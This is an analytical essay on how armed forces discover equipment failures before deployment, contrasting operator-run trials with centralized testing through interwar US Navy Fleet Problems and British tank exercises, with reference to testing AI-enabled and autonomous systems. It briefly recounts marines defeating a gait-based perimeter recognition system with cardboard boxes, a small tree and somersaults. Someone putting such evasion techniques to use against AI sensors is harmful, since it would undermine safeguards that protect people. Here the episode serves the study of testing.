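# Operator experimentation and the discovery of AI failures before deployment: evidence from military history

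## Operator trials, centralized testing and how failures go unnoticed

Armed forces have two broad ways of testing new equipment before they depend on it. A central authority, such as a technical bureau or a test agency, can run trials and judge the results against a list of requirements, or the people who will use the equipment in the field can try it out themselves. In some twentieth-century cases users found a dangerous fault that the experts had missed, and in others a central office found it. All of these cases raise the questions of who finds failures earlier and what has to be in place for someone to repair them before the equipment goes into service.

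Autonomous systems have made both questions pressing again. An autonomous system senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, with no person in continuous control. A human driver slows down when it starts to snow. An autonomous vehicle has to do that for itself, so someone has to find out beforehand how it behaves in snow, in fog, among pedestrians, and in combinations of these. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of combinations of conditions that one system might face in the billions or trillions, once weather, terrain, bystanders, adversaries and friendly units all vary together, which is too many for any designer to list. The Department also accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many of the most serious failures happen very rarely.

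Software that learns from data makes this worse. Testers usually handle a large range of conditions by testing at some points and assuming that the system behaves similarly in between. According to separate Department of Defense guidance on AI-enabled systems, this assumption is weak for machine-learning systems because their output often changes chaotically when the input changes a little, and there is no underlying theory to fill the gaps between test points. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article on why the US military expects too much of new weapons, gives an example. Developers trained an experimental target recognizer on a single missile seen at a slant. When it was shown several missiles from almost directly above, it worked about 25 percent of the time and assigned 90 percent confidence to its wrong answers.

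Armed forces already rely on software of this general kind. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days of its war in Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and process targets, sped up the work. An official it cites said that computer vision had raised the pace from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. At that pace, an error in one target out of every hundred would affect ten targets a day.

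### Who designs the trial

Here, an *operator* is a person who uses the system in the field, such as a submarine captain, a member of a radar crew or a soldier flying a drone. *Operator experimentation* means trials that operators design or run themselves, with freedom to vary how they use the system. *Centralized testing* means trials that a developer, technical bureau or test agency designs and judges against set requirements. Both are meant to find *failure modes*, which are particular ways in which a system does something other than what its users need, together with the conditions that cause them. The definition includes the conditions because people testing in warm water won't find a fault that appears only in cold water.

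Official practice instead classifies tests by their purpose. *Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its technical specification. The developer or the buying office usually runs it, starting with components and software and working up to the whole system. *Operational testing* checks whether typical users can do their job with the system under realistic conditions. According to the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), realism involves a system representative of production, an opposing force with countermeasures, and users with no more training than they would have in the field.

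Real soldiers operate the equipment in both operational testing and operator experimentation, but they choose what to try only in operator experimentation. Under *Realistic Operational Conditions*, guidance from the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, the test agencies design the test and give the participating troops detailed tactics and procedures. A crew that follows issued tactics will find faults that appear when people use the system as intended, but is less likely to find those that appear when somebody bored, frightened or clever uses it some other way.

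Many real trials combine operator experimentation with centralized testing. The Department of Defense now recommends "experimentation" as a separate method, in which a plan may explore a question instead of verifying a requirement, and the criteria for success may change along the way. Professional testers still write the plan, with developers and operational users as partners. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes another case that is hard to classify as either. A military recognition system for guarding perimeters had learned to pick out people from their gait and movement. A squad of marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of themselves, and somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet. The marines were acting as the system's opponents, not its operators, so this was not operator experimentation in the strict sense. But like experimenting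 operators, they were free to try things that no requirement covered.

Operators' freedom to experiment also has drawbacks. They seldom have good instruments and rarely write up null results, and exercises run by a fleet or division have rules too. *Exercise artificiality* is any rule or condition of a trial that differs from real use and can hide a failure or produce a false one. For example, if an umpire wrongly declares a ship sunk, everyone will learn the wrong lesson.

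### Where new methods come from

Scholars of military innovation have argued for forty years about whether change comes from the top or the bottom. Griffin's (2017) review of the field, *Military Innovation Studies*, follows a 2006 survey by Adam Grissom that sorted the field into four schools.

The first school goes back to Barry Posen's 1984 book on British, French and German doctrine between the world wars, which argued that innovation depends on civilian leaders working with "mavericks" inside the military. The second school looks to rivalry between the services, as when an army and an air force compete for a mission. The third looks at competition between branches within one service, and its main work is Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991). Rosen argued that a new way of fighting wins when its supporters gain wide backing for a new theory of victory. In his account, peacetime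 change is led mainly by respected senior officers who open a path to promotion for juniors practising the new method. Greco (2025) quotes this account at length in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, but adds a fair warning that Rosen drew it from a small number of large innovations, including radar and carrier aviation. The fourth school focuses on culture. In this view, senior leaders or an outside shock reshape an organization's habits, or the organization copies a foreign one.

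All four emphasize change led from the top, and Grissom complained that researchers knew far less about change that starts in field units. Studies of this bottom-up adaptation multiplied after 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. There are many cases of it. Greco's examples include the German 88-millimetre gun, an anti-aircraft weapon that a front-line battery used against attacking tanks in 1938, and the small drones that Ukrainian units and civilian hobbyists bought and modified before their high command had any policy on them. More than thirty operational units of the US Army now have some kind of innovation cell.

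But this literature explains how new methods arise and spread, not how anyone discovers that an existing system is defective. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, for instance, describes the long lag between the first workable laser-guided bombs and their wide use. Explaining why a working weapon took so long to catch on is nearly the reverse of explaining why a defective one stayed in service. Even within one case, a method and the knowledge of its flaws can come from different places. A service's leaders may adopt a method and learn of its flaws from the ranks, and a brilliant improvisation from a front-line workshop may have a defect that only a laboratory would notice. The schools are therefore useful here mainly for explaining who has the power to get a large organization to act on what a junior person knows.

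### Occurrence, recognition, correction

Cases across eighty years are easier to compare if we split the discovery of a failure into three steps: *occurrence*, when the failure happens in a trial; *recognition*, when someone sees it as a fault in the system; and *correction*, when someone with authority repairs it. This division is only a way to organize the cases, and it comes from neither the innovation literature nor the test manuals, but it separates the quite different events that "the tests missed it" can describe.

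The first two steps have simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the failure occurs in one trial, and *d* the probability that someone recognizes it when it does. One trial then leads to discovery with probability *pd* and passes without discovery with probability 1 − *pd*. If the trials are independent, *n* of them in a row pass without discovery with probability (1 − *pd*)^*n*. The chance of finding the failure at least once is what remains:

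1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If a failure occurs once in a hundred trials (*p* = 0.01) and observers never miss it (*d* = 1), the chance of finding it in a hundred trials is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If observers recognize it only half the time (*d* = 0.5), the chance drops to 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent. A 95 percent chance of finding it requires 299 trials in the first case and 598 in the second. A failure that occurs once in ten thousand trials may still be far too frequent for a weapon, but even with perfect observers, the chance of finding it in a hundred trials is about 1 percent.

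More trials help, but slowly, and only if *p* and *d* are both above zero. If either is zero, the expression becomes 1 − 1^*n*, which is zero for any number of trials *n*.

*p* can be zero in testing but not in use if the tests leave out the conditions that cause the failure. Suppose a sensor fails in one trial out of ten in heavy rain and never in dry weather, and that it rains heavily for a tenth of the time in real use. Across all use *p* is 0.01, as before, but on a desert range it is zero. Ten trials in heavy rain give a 65 percent chance of finding the fault, slightly better than a hundred trials in mixed weather. Finding the fault therefore depends mostly on whether someone tests in rain, by design or by chance. This is the best argument for letting operators vary the conditions, since they may come across ones that nobody planned to test. It is just as good an argument for having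 central testers deliberately look for conditions that cause failures.

Organizations that test military systems have often had reasons not to look for failures. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that contractors and the Pentagon apparently designed tests around situations in which a system could "do well". It blamed incentives, because a program that showed failures early risked losing its funding. The committee wanted testers to push systems to the limits of what they could withstand, early enough that changing the design would still be cheap.

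In the Council's account, a system typically reaches its first failure two to four times sooner in operational testing than under the milder conditions of developmental testing. Nine years later, the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) still treated this gap as a problem. If *p* rises by the same factor, from 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.04, the chance of discovery in a hundred trials rises from 63 percent to between 87 and 98 percent. This illustration is rough because the Council's ratio pools every kind of failure and doesn't measure the change in any single one. Some failure modes presumably occur equally often in both settings, and some occur in only one.

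Simulation can raise *n* almost without limit, but it can't reveal failures that depend on conditions missing from the simulation. The Department of Defense describes simulations that run faster than real time and take an autonomous system through trillions of scenarios, but it also lists the realism of simulated environments among the method's limitations. If the builders of the simulation left out wet sand, *p* for a failure on wet sand is zero in every run. The runs also aren't independent in the sense that the formula requires if they all rest on the same mistaken model of the terrain.

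A failure can occur in a trial and still go unrecognized. A crew may blame a miss on bad luck or its own poor aim, or nobody may be measuring the quantity that has gone wrong. The test equipment may also contain the same error as the system, which is a *shared blind spot*. For example, the American Mark 14 torpedo ran deeper than its setting, and the instrument that should have revealed this was wrong in the same direction. Repeating the test cannot expose such a fault, because *d* is zero for every observer who trusts the instrument. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, lowers *d* more gradually. The target recognizer's 90 percent confidence in wrong answers makes this bias likely.

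Neither operators nor central testers have the higher *d* for every kind of failure. Operators know what they need from the system, so they quickly notice that the target is still afloat, but they may not know why. A laboratory can measure a weapon's depth error to the foot without ever testing whether the weapon sinks ships. One would expect operators to be good at finding failures that are obvious from the outcome of a task, and central testers to be good at finding those that only instruments or long statistical records reveal.

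A fault gets fixed only when someone who controls the design and the money believes the report, and that person is seldom the one who found the fault. The National Research Council noted that contractors' test data were often proprietary, so government testers could not see what the developer already knew. It also noted that the Pentagon did most of its testing too late to improve the design, and that test results alone had rarely ended a critical program.

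Soldiers who find a fault tend to work around it. Griffin cites research by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggests that when small units adapt very well, the institution can face less pressure to learn. Nina Kollars saw a related pattern with gun trucks, the cargo vehicles that soldiers armed for convoy duty. She concluded that informal networks dealt well with the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce permanent change. The next unit may then have to rediscover the same fault.

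Greco gives a counterexample. Floyd Holley, a US Marine in Afghanistan, was tired of searching for buried bombs with a useless metal detector and his bare hands, so he made a hooked probe from bamboo, duct tape and a farmer's scythe. The Marine Corps noticed, mass-produced the "Holley stick" and issued it to every unit deploying there. Holley both recognized the failure and devised the remedy, but it took the Corps to spread it to other units.

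It is doubtful how far the Pentagon has made such a channel part of its routine work. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found that Pentagon test policies did not fully match leading practice on four points, including involving testers early and gathering feedback from users repeatedly. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and did not accept one.

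### What past cases can support

Historians' cases are not a random sample. A failure that kills a crew or loses a battle leads to an inquiry, which produces documents, while one that a draughtsman corrects leaves at most a revised drawing. The record therefore contains few of the quiet successes of centralized testing, and few of those of operators, who may fix a problem without telling anyone. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* observes that people also hear little about innovations that experience showed were not worth the trouble. Access affects the recent evidence too, and Griffin points out that much of the best work since 2006 depended on Western armed forces being unusually willing to let academics in.

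For these reasons, the well-known cases cannot provide a reliable estimate of the share of failures that operators find. The bias could run either way, and its size is unknown. But a well-documented case can show when the failure first occurred, who could have seen it, who did, and how long it went unrepaired. Cases in which operators missed a failure, or a central office caught it, matter more than their number suggests because they test the appealing idea that operators in the field are always right.

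The technology has also changed. Engineers wrote the decision rules of older systems by hand or built them into gears and valves, whereas AI systems derive theirs from patterns in training data, as the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains. A design fault in a torpedo was present in every copy until someone changed the design, so testers had to find it only once. Training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so the next version may lack a known fault but have a new one. Lessons about how organizations treat bad news probably apply to AI better than lessons about how many trials are enough. Central test procedures are still catching up. When the manual took effect in December 2024, it excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, until test methods for them matured. By August 2026, Maven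 had incorporated generative models, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

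## Exercises between the wars: American carriers and British tanks

In the 1920s the US Navy had its first aircraft carriers and the British Army had new tanks fast enough to leave the infantry behind, but neither service had a settled way of fighting with them. Both tried the machines out in large peacetime exercises, with ordinary crews and an opposing side, more than ten years before they needed them in a major war. The exercises tested whole forces and their tactics rather than single devices, so a failure mode here is a way such a force gets beaten. Serious faults appeared in both countries' exercises. The Navy dealt with many of the faults it saw, but its exercises hid others. The British Army clearly saw one of its worst faults but still built its armoured divisions around the failing idea.

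### How a Fleet Problem worked

From 1923 to 1940 the US Navy held 21 Fleet Problems, mock wars between two parts of the fleet. For most of this period few of its ships had duties abroad, so the Navy could gather a large share of them at the end of the training year. Russell (2021), in *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, counts ten problems that tested parts of War Plan Orange, the plan for a war with Japan, and seven set in the Caribbean. The 1937 problem involved 152 ships and 496 aircraft.

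Each side received a scenario and an objective, such as attacking or defending the Panama Canal, and its commander decided how to pursue it. This freedom within a scenario, called free play, extended to very junior officers. In Fleet Problem III, in January 1924, the attackers mounted several irregular operations against the canal. An ensign who had left the Naval Academy the year before carried out the most notable one, and StrategyPage's *Ensign Hederman Blocks up the Panama Canal* reprints his official report.

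Nobody could fire live shells, so umpires decided who had hit whom and how badly. Ships signalled gunfire with fireworks or searchlights, or fired small one-pounder guns mounted on top of the big ones. Torpedo damage was hard to judge until the Navy introduced dummy torpedoes. Even so, cheating was rare, according to The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020), which discusses Albert Nofi's history of the exercises. The umpires could also overrule admirals. Time magazine reported that in one early exercise they ordered a commander back when he took his battleships to sea while the rest of his fleet was still in the canal.

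When the Navy lacked a type of ship, it used a stand-in. In Fleet Problem I, in 1923, its only carrier, *Langley*, was still on sea trials, so two battleships played carriers, each with one seaplane that represented fifteen. The "carrier" *Oklahoma* sent its seaplane against the Panama Canal and "destroyed" the locks on the Pacific side. Some conservative officers attributed this success to inaccurate simulation and an unprepared Army defence. Their criticism was reasonable, because one seaplane reaching a lock is little evidence that fifteen could take off together, find it and hit it. The Navy still sensibly concluded that it needed real carriers, and escorts that could keep up with the fleet.

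Each problem ended with a critique that usually lasted several days. In 1925, 800 officers attended the critique of Fleet Problem V, representing every command down to single ships and battalions. Commanders explained their decisions in front of the people who had carried them out or fought against them. An officer who believed he had slipped past the enemy could learn there that they had been tracking him. These critiques raised *d*, the chance that someone recognizes a failure once it has occurred. StrategyPage's *Book Review* lists among Nofi's lessons that a navy should hold the critique at once, since most participants will have moved to new jobs a few months later.

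### Reeves and the *Langley*

Joseph Reeves, who did more than anyone to make American carriers useful in these exercises, was not a pilot. In 1925, already a captain, he passed a course that taught senior officers about flying, and he took command of the Battle Fleet's aircraft. He had just come from the Naval War College, the Navy's school for senior officers. In his introductory lecture, quoted by the history site Naval Gazing (2025), he told his aviators that they had no coordinated tactics and no idea what their aircraft could and could not do. He then gave them a list of questions about how a carrier and its aircraft could become useful to the fleet, and began working out the answers.

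*Langley* was a converted coal ship that could carry at most 36 planes and make about 15 knots. Reeves changed how its crew loaded the flight deck and increased the tempo of take-offs and landings. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* records that some of the longer-serving aviators thought the changes were dangerous.

In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Spreads Its Golden Wings* (1961), a former squadron commander recalls the day Reeves decided to break the record for carrier landings. The ship was pitching 25 or 30 feet and the wind was above 50 knots, while the planes landed at 55. With the ship's own speed added, the air was moving over the deck about as fast as the planes flew when landing. When the squadron commander explained this, Reeves replied that they would steam downwind. They did not, but the squadron completed 128 take-offs and landings that day. It broke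 several landing gears and lost one aeroplane.

The Navy's historians nevertheless credit Reeves's fast-paced flying with an excellent safety record overall, and his methods became the basis of all later American carrier operations. Only a practised crew could find out how many planes *Langley* could operate, because a designer could not have worked that out from the area of the deck. The experienced operators had judged the limit by what they were used to doing, and it took a newcomer, Reeves, to make them test it.

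### Fleet Problem IX, January 1929

By the end of 1928 the Navy had two much larger carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Each carried more than 80 aircraft and could make 33 knots. They were on opposite sides in Fleet Problem IX. A Black fleet under Admiral William Pratt had to disable the Panama Canal before imaginary Blue reinforcements coming from Virginia could use it to reach the Pacific. A Blue fleet under Vice Admiral Montgomery Taylor had to protect the canal. Time's *Canal Destroyed*, written that week, gives Black 99 ships and Blue 75. *Langley* had broken down, and a tender with one large Sikorsky aircraft took its place.

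Pratt wanted to take his striking force, including *Saratoga*, south towards the Galápagos Islands and approach the canal from there, but the Navy's budget did not cover enough fuel for all his destroyers to go that way. Reeves, by now a rear admiral in charge of the Battle Fleet's aircraft, suggested sending only *Saratoga* and one cruiser, *Omaha*, on a fast run to the launch point. Pratt approved. The admiral aboard *Omaha* outranked Reeves but handed him command, since this was mainly a job for aircraft. The first trial of an independent carrier force therefore came about partly because of a peacetime fuel shortage, an artificial feature of the exercise.

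On 25 January, false reports about the position of Black's battleships led *Lexington* to begin launching a strike. The battleships were only 15 miles away, hidden in a squall, and they came out and opened fire while the carrier was still launching. The Navy's historians think *Lexington* should have counted as sunk. To keep it in the exercise, the umpires ruled it heavily damaged, restricted its flying for a time and limited its speed to 18 knots.

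Meanwhile, Reeves's two ships reached the western edge of the Blue patrols. They "sank" a destroyer, but it had already radioed their position. Late that day *Saratoga* "sank" the cruiser *Detroit* with its guns. *Omaha* was running out of fuel, so *Detroit* was ordered to change sides and replace it as *Saratoga*'s escort. *Detroit* broke the rules by continuing to send information to the Blue commander. Taylor sent *Lexington* after *Saratoga*, but *Lexington* was too slow at its reduced speed to get close enough to find the other carrier.

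At 5:48 the next morning, *Saratoga* began launching 70 aircraft (45, according to *Time*) 140 miles from the canal. They reached the locks at about seven, took the defenders completely by surprise and drove off the few Army fighters on patrol. The umpires judged the locks destroyed and the canal unusable. Black lost no planes to enemy action, although several ran low on fuel and had to land and "surrender".

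After the launch, *Saratoga* ran into fog. Blue battleships found it at fairly close range and "sank" it. A little later, a Blue submarine fired torpedoes at it, and the umpires ruled it sunk again. It was back in action for the rest of the problem, which included a dawn gun battle with *Lexington* at about nine miles.

Under strict rulings, the Navy would have lost both of its large carriers in about two days. The umpires had a good reason to be lenient, because once a ship leaves an exercise, its crew and opponents learn nothing more from it. But their leniency made carriers look sturdier than they were. The "destruction" of the locks was also an umpire's opinion. The more reliable findings were what physically happened. A carrier travelled apart from the battle fleet, launched a large strike in the dark and got it to a defended target unnoticed. Enemy battleships then came within gun range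 of the carrier.

These physical findings are also the main benefit of free play at sea. Filipoff reports in *The Navy's New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure* that when the Pacific Fleet recently revived the Fleet Problems, it discovered that it had never performed a critical tactic that its routine exercises took for granted.

The two most senior officers drew opposite lessons in 1929. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole US Fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried that commanders had put the carriers, especially *Saratoga*, in great danger. Pratt thought that closing the canal was worth risking *Saratoga*, and even losing it. They agreed on what had happened but not on how much a carrier was worth, which an exercise cannot settle. Both lessons appeared in later Navy practice. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, one of Reeves's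 staff officers later called the raid the first step towards the carrier task forces of the Pacific war. In the 1930 problem, according to Naval Aviation News, the Navy defined carriers as a complete tactical unit that worked with cruisers and destroyers as a fast striking force, which gave them some of the protection that *Saratoga* had lacked.

### From the fleet to the college and the bureaus

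The Navy could follow up a finding from an exercise in several places. The Naval War College in Newport played war games that could include ships nobody had built. In a 1923 game, one side had five carriers, more than any country then owned, and launched 200 planes from them. *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (Daniels, 2023) describes how the fleet then tried out ideas from the games at sea. Reeves took questions from the games to *Langley* himself.

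Results also went to the Bureau of Aeronautics, the technical office for naval aircraft, under Rear Admiral William Moffett. He pushed for flying boats, airships, fighters, dive bombers and torpedo bombers, and used games and exercises to find out which worked best. By the 1930s the Navy was building its carrier air groups mainly around fighters and dive bombers. By 1931 Moffett had enough evidence to argue openly that the fleet should centre on the carrier. That year, Fleet Problem XII set a force with many aircraft and one battleship against a traditional fleet with nine battleships, and it showed how much fuel and other supplies carrier operations would consume.

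The fleet wrote its conclusions into manuals. *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific* (Hone, 2009) describes the battle plans of 1930, the first standard plans for the entire fleet in action, and their revisions in 1934 and 1940. Exercises had repeatedly shown, for example, that a dispersed battle fleet risked being defeated one part at a time, so the manuals called for concentration. Even before the Navy had carriers, a series of tactical exercises in the Atlantic Fleet encouraged junior officers to experiment, according to *Exploring the Options* (Hone, 2019).

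This combined operator experimentation with centralized testing, and each covered some of the other's gaps. The college could study a future fleet, and the existing fleet could discover what the college's rules had left out. But if they shared an assumption, years could pass without either finding evidence against it.

### What the exercises hid

Submarines are the clearest example. The Navy first tried to use them as scouts and ambushers for the battle fleet, and the Fleet Problems usefully soon showed that they were too slow. But the exercises often took place in confined waters and calm seas, where surface ships and aircraft find submarines more easily than in the open ocean. Senior officers severely reprimanded captains whose submarines were detected and encouraged captains to attack from deep water, so the captains learned to be cautious. Russell reports that the Navy removed nearly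 30 percent of its submarine commanders in 1942 for ineffectiveness in combat.

The submarine crews had also not practised sinking merchant ships without warning, their job after Pearl Harbor, because international law forbade it. In the notation of the previous section, *p* was zero for any failure that depended on such attacks. Powers notes that the practice firings had also failed to reveal the defects in the torpedoes. Luckily, the Navy had built submarines with the range to cross the Pacific and return, which suited the new campaign well. They eventually sank more than half of all the Japanese tonnage lost.

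Night fighting is more disputed. The Navy fared badly in several night battles around Guadalcanal in 1942, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Surface Lessons of Guadalcanal* attributes the Navy's uneven performance mainly to its lack of a night-fighting doctrine. Hone disagrees in part, objecting in *'Give Them Hell'* (2006) that studies of these battles had largely ignored the Navy's prewar tactics. The Navy had drilled cruisers and destroyers in "night search and attack", a procedure for finding and damaging the enemy's battle fleet on the night before the main action.

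According to Hone, the Navy had neglected small actions. Fleet manuals barely covered them, and each squadron commander wrote his own instructions. This worked in peacetime because the same ships stayed together and could practise under the same commander. It also worked in war when those conditions held, as at Balikpapan and Cape Esperance. By November 1942, losses and the pace of operations had forced the Navy to assemble groups of ships hastily, and it suffered severely. If Hone is right, the harmful artificial feature of peacetime training was that squadrons stayed together, which hid how much their success depended on crews knowing each other's habits. This would have been easy to miss because it arose without anyone writing a special rule.

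The exercises could hardly have covered radar, because the US Navy had no operational sets before 1940. An article in Military Strategy Magazine points out that the War College's games assumed ships fighting at night would rely on searchlights and star shells. Crews went into battle in 1942 with new radar and unclear guidance on when to use it.

### Did carrier doctrine need a war?

In *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (2026), the historian Marcus Jones argues that the Fleet Problems left most of the Navy's adaptation to carriers unfinished. He accepts that the 1929 canal raid and a simulated carrier attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932 revealed what carriers could do. But the official evaluations focused on operational shortcomings, and the battleship stayed at the centre of the Navy's plans. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King warned in his guidance against using carriers for sustained strikes.

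The battles of 1942 then showed how little the Navy knew about using several carriers together. Dive-bomber squadrons failed to coordinate at Midway. Off Guadalcanal, carriers operated singly or in loose pairs, their launch schedules conflicted, and the officers directing fighters by radio were unreliable. The Navy lost *Wasp* and *Hornet*. Admirals in the Pacific proposed reforms, King's staff issued two bulletins on the lessons in March 1943, and a new Pacific Fleet manual followed in mid-1943. The Navy did not put the whole system into practice until early 1944, when Task Force 58 operated with several carriers in each group, common procedures and centralized fighter direction.

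This chronology is hard to dispute, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "carrier doctrine matured only in war". For much of the period the Navy had only two large carriers, and it usually put them on opposite sides in exercises. When they were on the same side, they worked in separate groups or stayed close to the battleships, so failures of coordination within a multi-carrier group could not occur. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), the United States had built seventeen large new carriers by the end of the war, and fleet practice with large groups had to wait for ships like these. Radar mattered too because without it, as Trent Hone explains, a carrier's best defence was to stay hidden. Keeping carriers apart was therefore reasonable in 1935 and became a mistake only when radar could direct fighters to meet an attack. Given this, King's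 caution in 1939 seems less backward.

Other parts of the doctrine did come from peacetime. By the late 1920s, Reeves's crews had worked out how to operate a crowded deck at speed, and the Navy tested the independent striking force in 1929. Hone also finds that the new manuals kept the Navy's basic tactical principles, such as concentration and coordinated attack, although the ways of applying them changed.

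Hone and Jones differ more sharply over how the Navy learned during the war. *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* (Hone, 2017) credits a learning system that the Navy had developed since the start of the century. Jones finds little sign of a system in 1942. He describes memos by individual admirals, and bulletins that came out months after the battles. Both could be right if the Fleet Problems had produced officers who were used to criticizing an operation frankly and trying something else, but no office to collect what they learned. This is plausible but hard to test, because every senior American officer of 1942 had served in the same Navy.

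### The British mechanized experiments

The British Army began its own experiments in 1927 with the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade. They tested an idea from the military writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart and from Royal Tank Corps officers such as George Lindsay and Percy Hobart. These men believed that a force almost entirely of tanks could drive around an enemy army and paralyse it from behind, with hardly any help from infantry or artillery. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, calls this "armoured maneuver" and follows it from the first trials to combat in North Africa.

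The 1927 season ended with an exercise in which the mechanized force had to take high ground against an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry. The infantry marched through the night and got there first. In 1928 the same division, now with some tanks, armoured cars and extra artillery, fought the mechanized force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate. The director of the exercises, Major General Sir John Burnett-Stuart, said openly that he had designed them to bring out the armoured force's limitations rather than show off its powers. The National Research Council later asked American weapons testers to do much the same.

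The trials were artificial in many ways. The army lacked suitable vehicles, and one experimental medium tank could cost more than the annual budget for tank experiments. White and green flags stood for anti-tank weapons, and umpires judged their effect. But the breakdowns were real, and many of the medium tanks failed even on short trips.

Several people recognized the weaknesses. The officer commanding the force wrote that mechanized formations were vulnerable to artillery and anti-tank weapons. A general staff memorandum criticized attacks in which nobody had arranged covering fire against the enemy's guns. Yet Liddell Hart declared that the 1927 season had shown a mechanized force could strike freely, and he took the 1928 results to mean that the force needed a higher proportion of tanks. He complained that the flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", whereas no infantry division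 could afford enough real guns to surround itself. More importantly, Field Marshal Sir George Milne, the head of the army, told the force in September 1927 that it was "on absolutely the right lines".

The last large trial took place in 1934. Lindsay had come to favour combining tanks with infantry and artillery, while Hobart preferred an independent tank brigade. They agreed to form a temporary force from the Tank Brigade, an infantry brigade, mechanized artillery and other supporting units, with Lindsay in command. The force had three days to break through an unmechanized infantry division and destroy its supply and command centres. The defenders got motorized units behind the force, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's leadership, and Hobart's concept prevailed. The last armoured division designed before the war had only one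 infantry battalion, although four later became standard.

### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Kuo thinks that military innovation can weaken an armed service, although writers on the subject usually assume that it makes one stronger. He thinks this is most likely when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers despair of doing their job by ordinary means, so they listen to radical proposals for doing more with less. They interpret thin evidence generously, rush the new method into use and let older skills decline to free resources for it. If the new method then fails in war, the service can't fall back on the old ones.

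The British Army fits this description. After the First World War it had to police an empire that covered a quarter of the globe, but within two years of the Armistice it had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000. From 1919 the cabinet told the armed forces to budget as if there would be no great war for ten years. An all-tank force seemed to offer a way to win European wars and control the empire with fewer men and less money.

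The German army was also short of means, because the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men and banned tanks. But it had one main task, war with its neighbours, and it expected to rearm. It considered two radical ideas. It gave up the first, a small, highly mobile professional army, after the Ruhr crisis of 1923 exposed faulty assumptions behind it. It never adopted the second, a plan for guerrilla resistance, because guerrilla warfare failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. The Germans thus let exercises decide a question in the years when British enthusiasts were explaining away exercise results. They later fitted tanks into the methods they had used in 1918 and trained them to work with infantry, artillery and engineers.

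The two approaches met in the Libyan and Egyptian desert, which British tank officers considered ideal for their methods. From March 1941 to June 1942 the British usually had more tanks, infantry and artillery than their opponents, but they suffered repeated defeats. Even when they relieved Tobruk in late 1941, they lost a great many tanks. German units drew British tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns. British artillery could have suppressed those guns, but the armoured divisions had left their artillery and infantry in the rear. Infantry commanders had come to rely on tanks for protection and refused to move without them, which scattered the tank force.

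The British recovered in the second half of 1942. Infantry received more anti-tank weapons, and artillery again fired in concentrated, coordinated barrages. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein, in October, the army spent almost two months rehearsing attacks by infantry, artillery and tanks together. The opening bombardment destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns. General Montgomery had predicted a battle of 10 to 12 days and told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and there were 13,110 casualties. The army performed better as it returned to the methods of 1918, which Kuo considers strong evidence that abandoning them had caused its earlier problems.

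The older explanation, which Liddell Hart promoted and which dominated until the 1980s, is that conservative generals held back the tank pioneers. Kuo rejects it, along with several others:

- **Lack of money.** It left the British with little experience of a proper medium tank, but the Germans had even less experience and developed their methods largely with dummy tanks.
- **The technology itself.** Both armies were working with the same kind of machine, so the tank cannot explain why one of them used it badly.
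- **British strategic culture.** A country that relied on sea power should have put its inventive effort into the navy, yet the army innovated radically.
- **Army culture.** Historians have blamed regimental loyalties and gentleman officers who disliked machines. Kuo replies that every head of the army in the period accepted mechanization, and that most cavalry officers wanted it to succeed once it came.
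- **Rommel and German fighting quality.** Both were present for most of the campaign, so they cannot explain why British results changed in 1942.

The last reply is less conclusive than it looks, because the British also changed commanders in the summer of 1942 and had time to train, and Rommel's advance had already lost momentum. Kuo accepts that a battle's outcome has more than one cause and offers the German comparison as an illustration rather than a direct test.

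The US Navy is also hard for him to explain. Its budgets fell in the 1920s while Japan acquired island bases between Hawaii and the Philippines, and the Navy still had to defend the Philippines. This looks a lot like a wicked mismatch, but the Navy did not gamble on carriers or scrap its battleships. Perhaps an isolationist public kept its commitments smaller than they appear on paper. If not, how a service tests new ideas must matter as well as the pressure it is under.

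### Did the trials show the fault?

The British exercises showed clearly that the mechanized force broke down often and could fail to reach its objective, because these things physically happened. They were much weaker evidence on whether tanks could survive anti-tank guns without infantry and artillery, which was the question that mattered most in the desert. The umpires had to assume how many tanks a gun would destroy, and the two sides disagreed about exactly that. Liddell Hart's complaint about the flags was therefore partly fair. The 1934 trial was even harder to interpret, because the losing force had infantry and artillery. Its defeat could count against Lindsay, mixed forces or tanks in general, and the Royal Tank Corps chose the interpretation that suited it.

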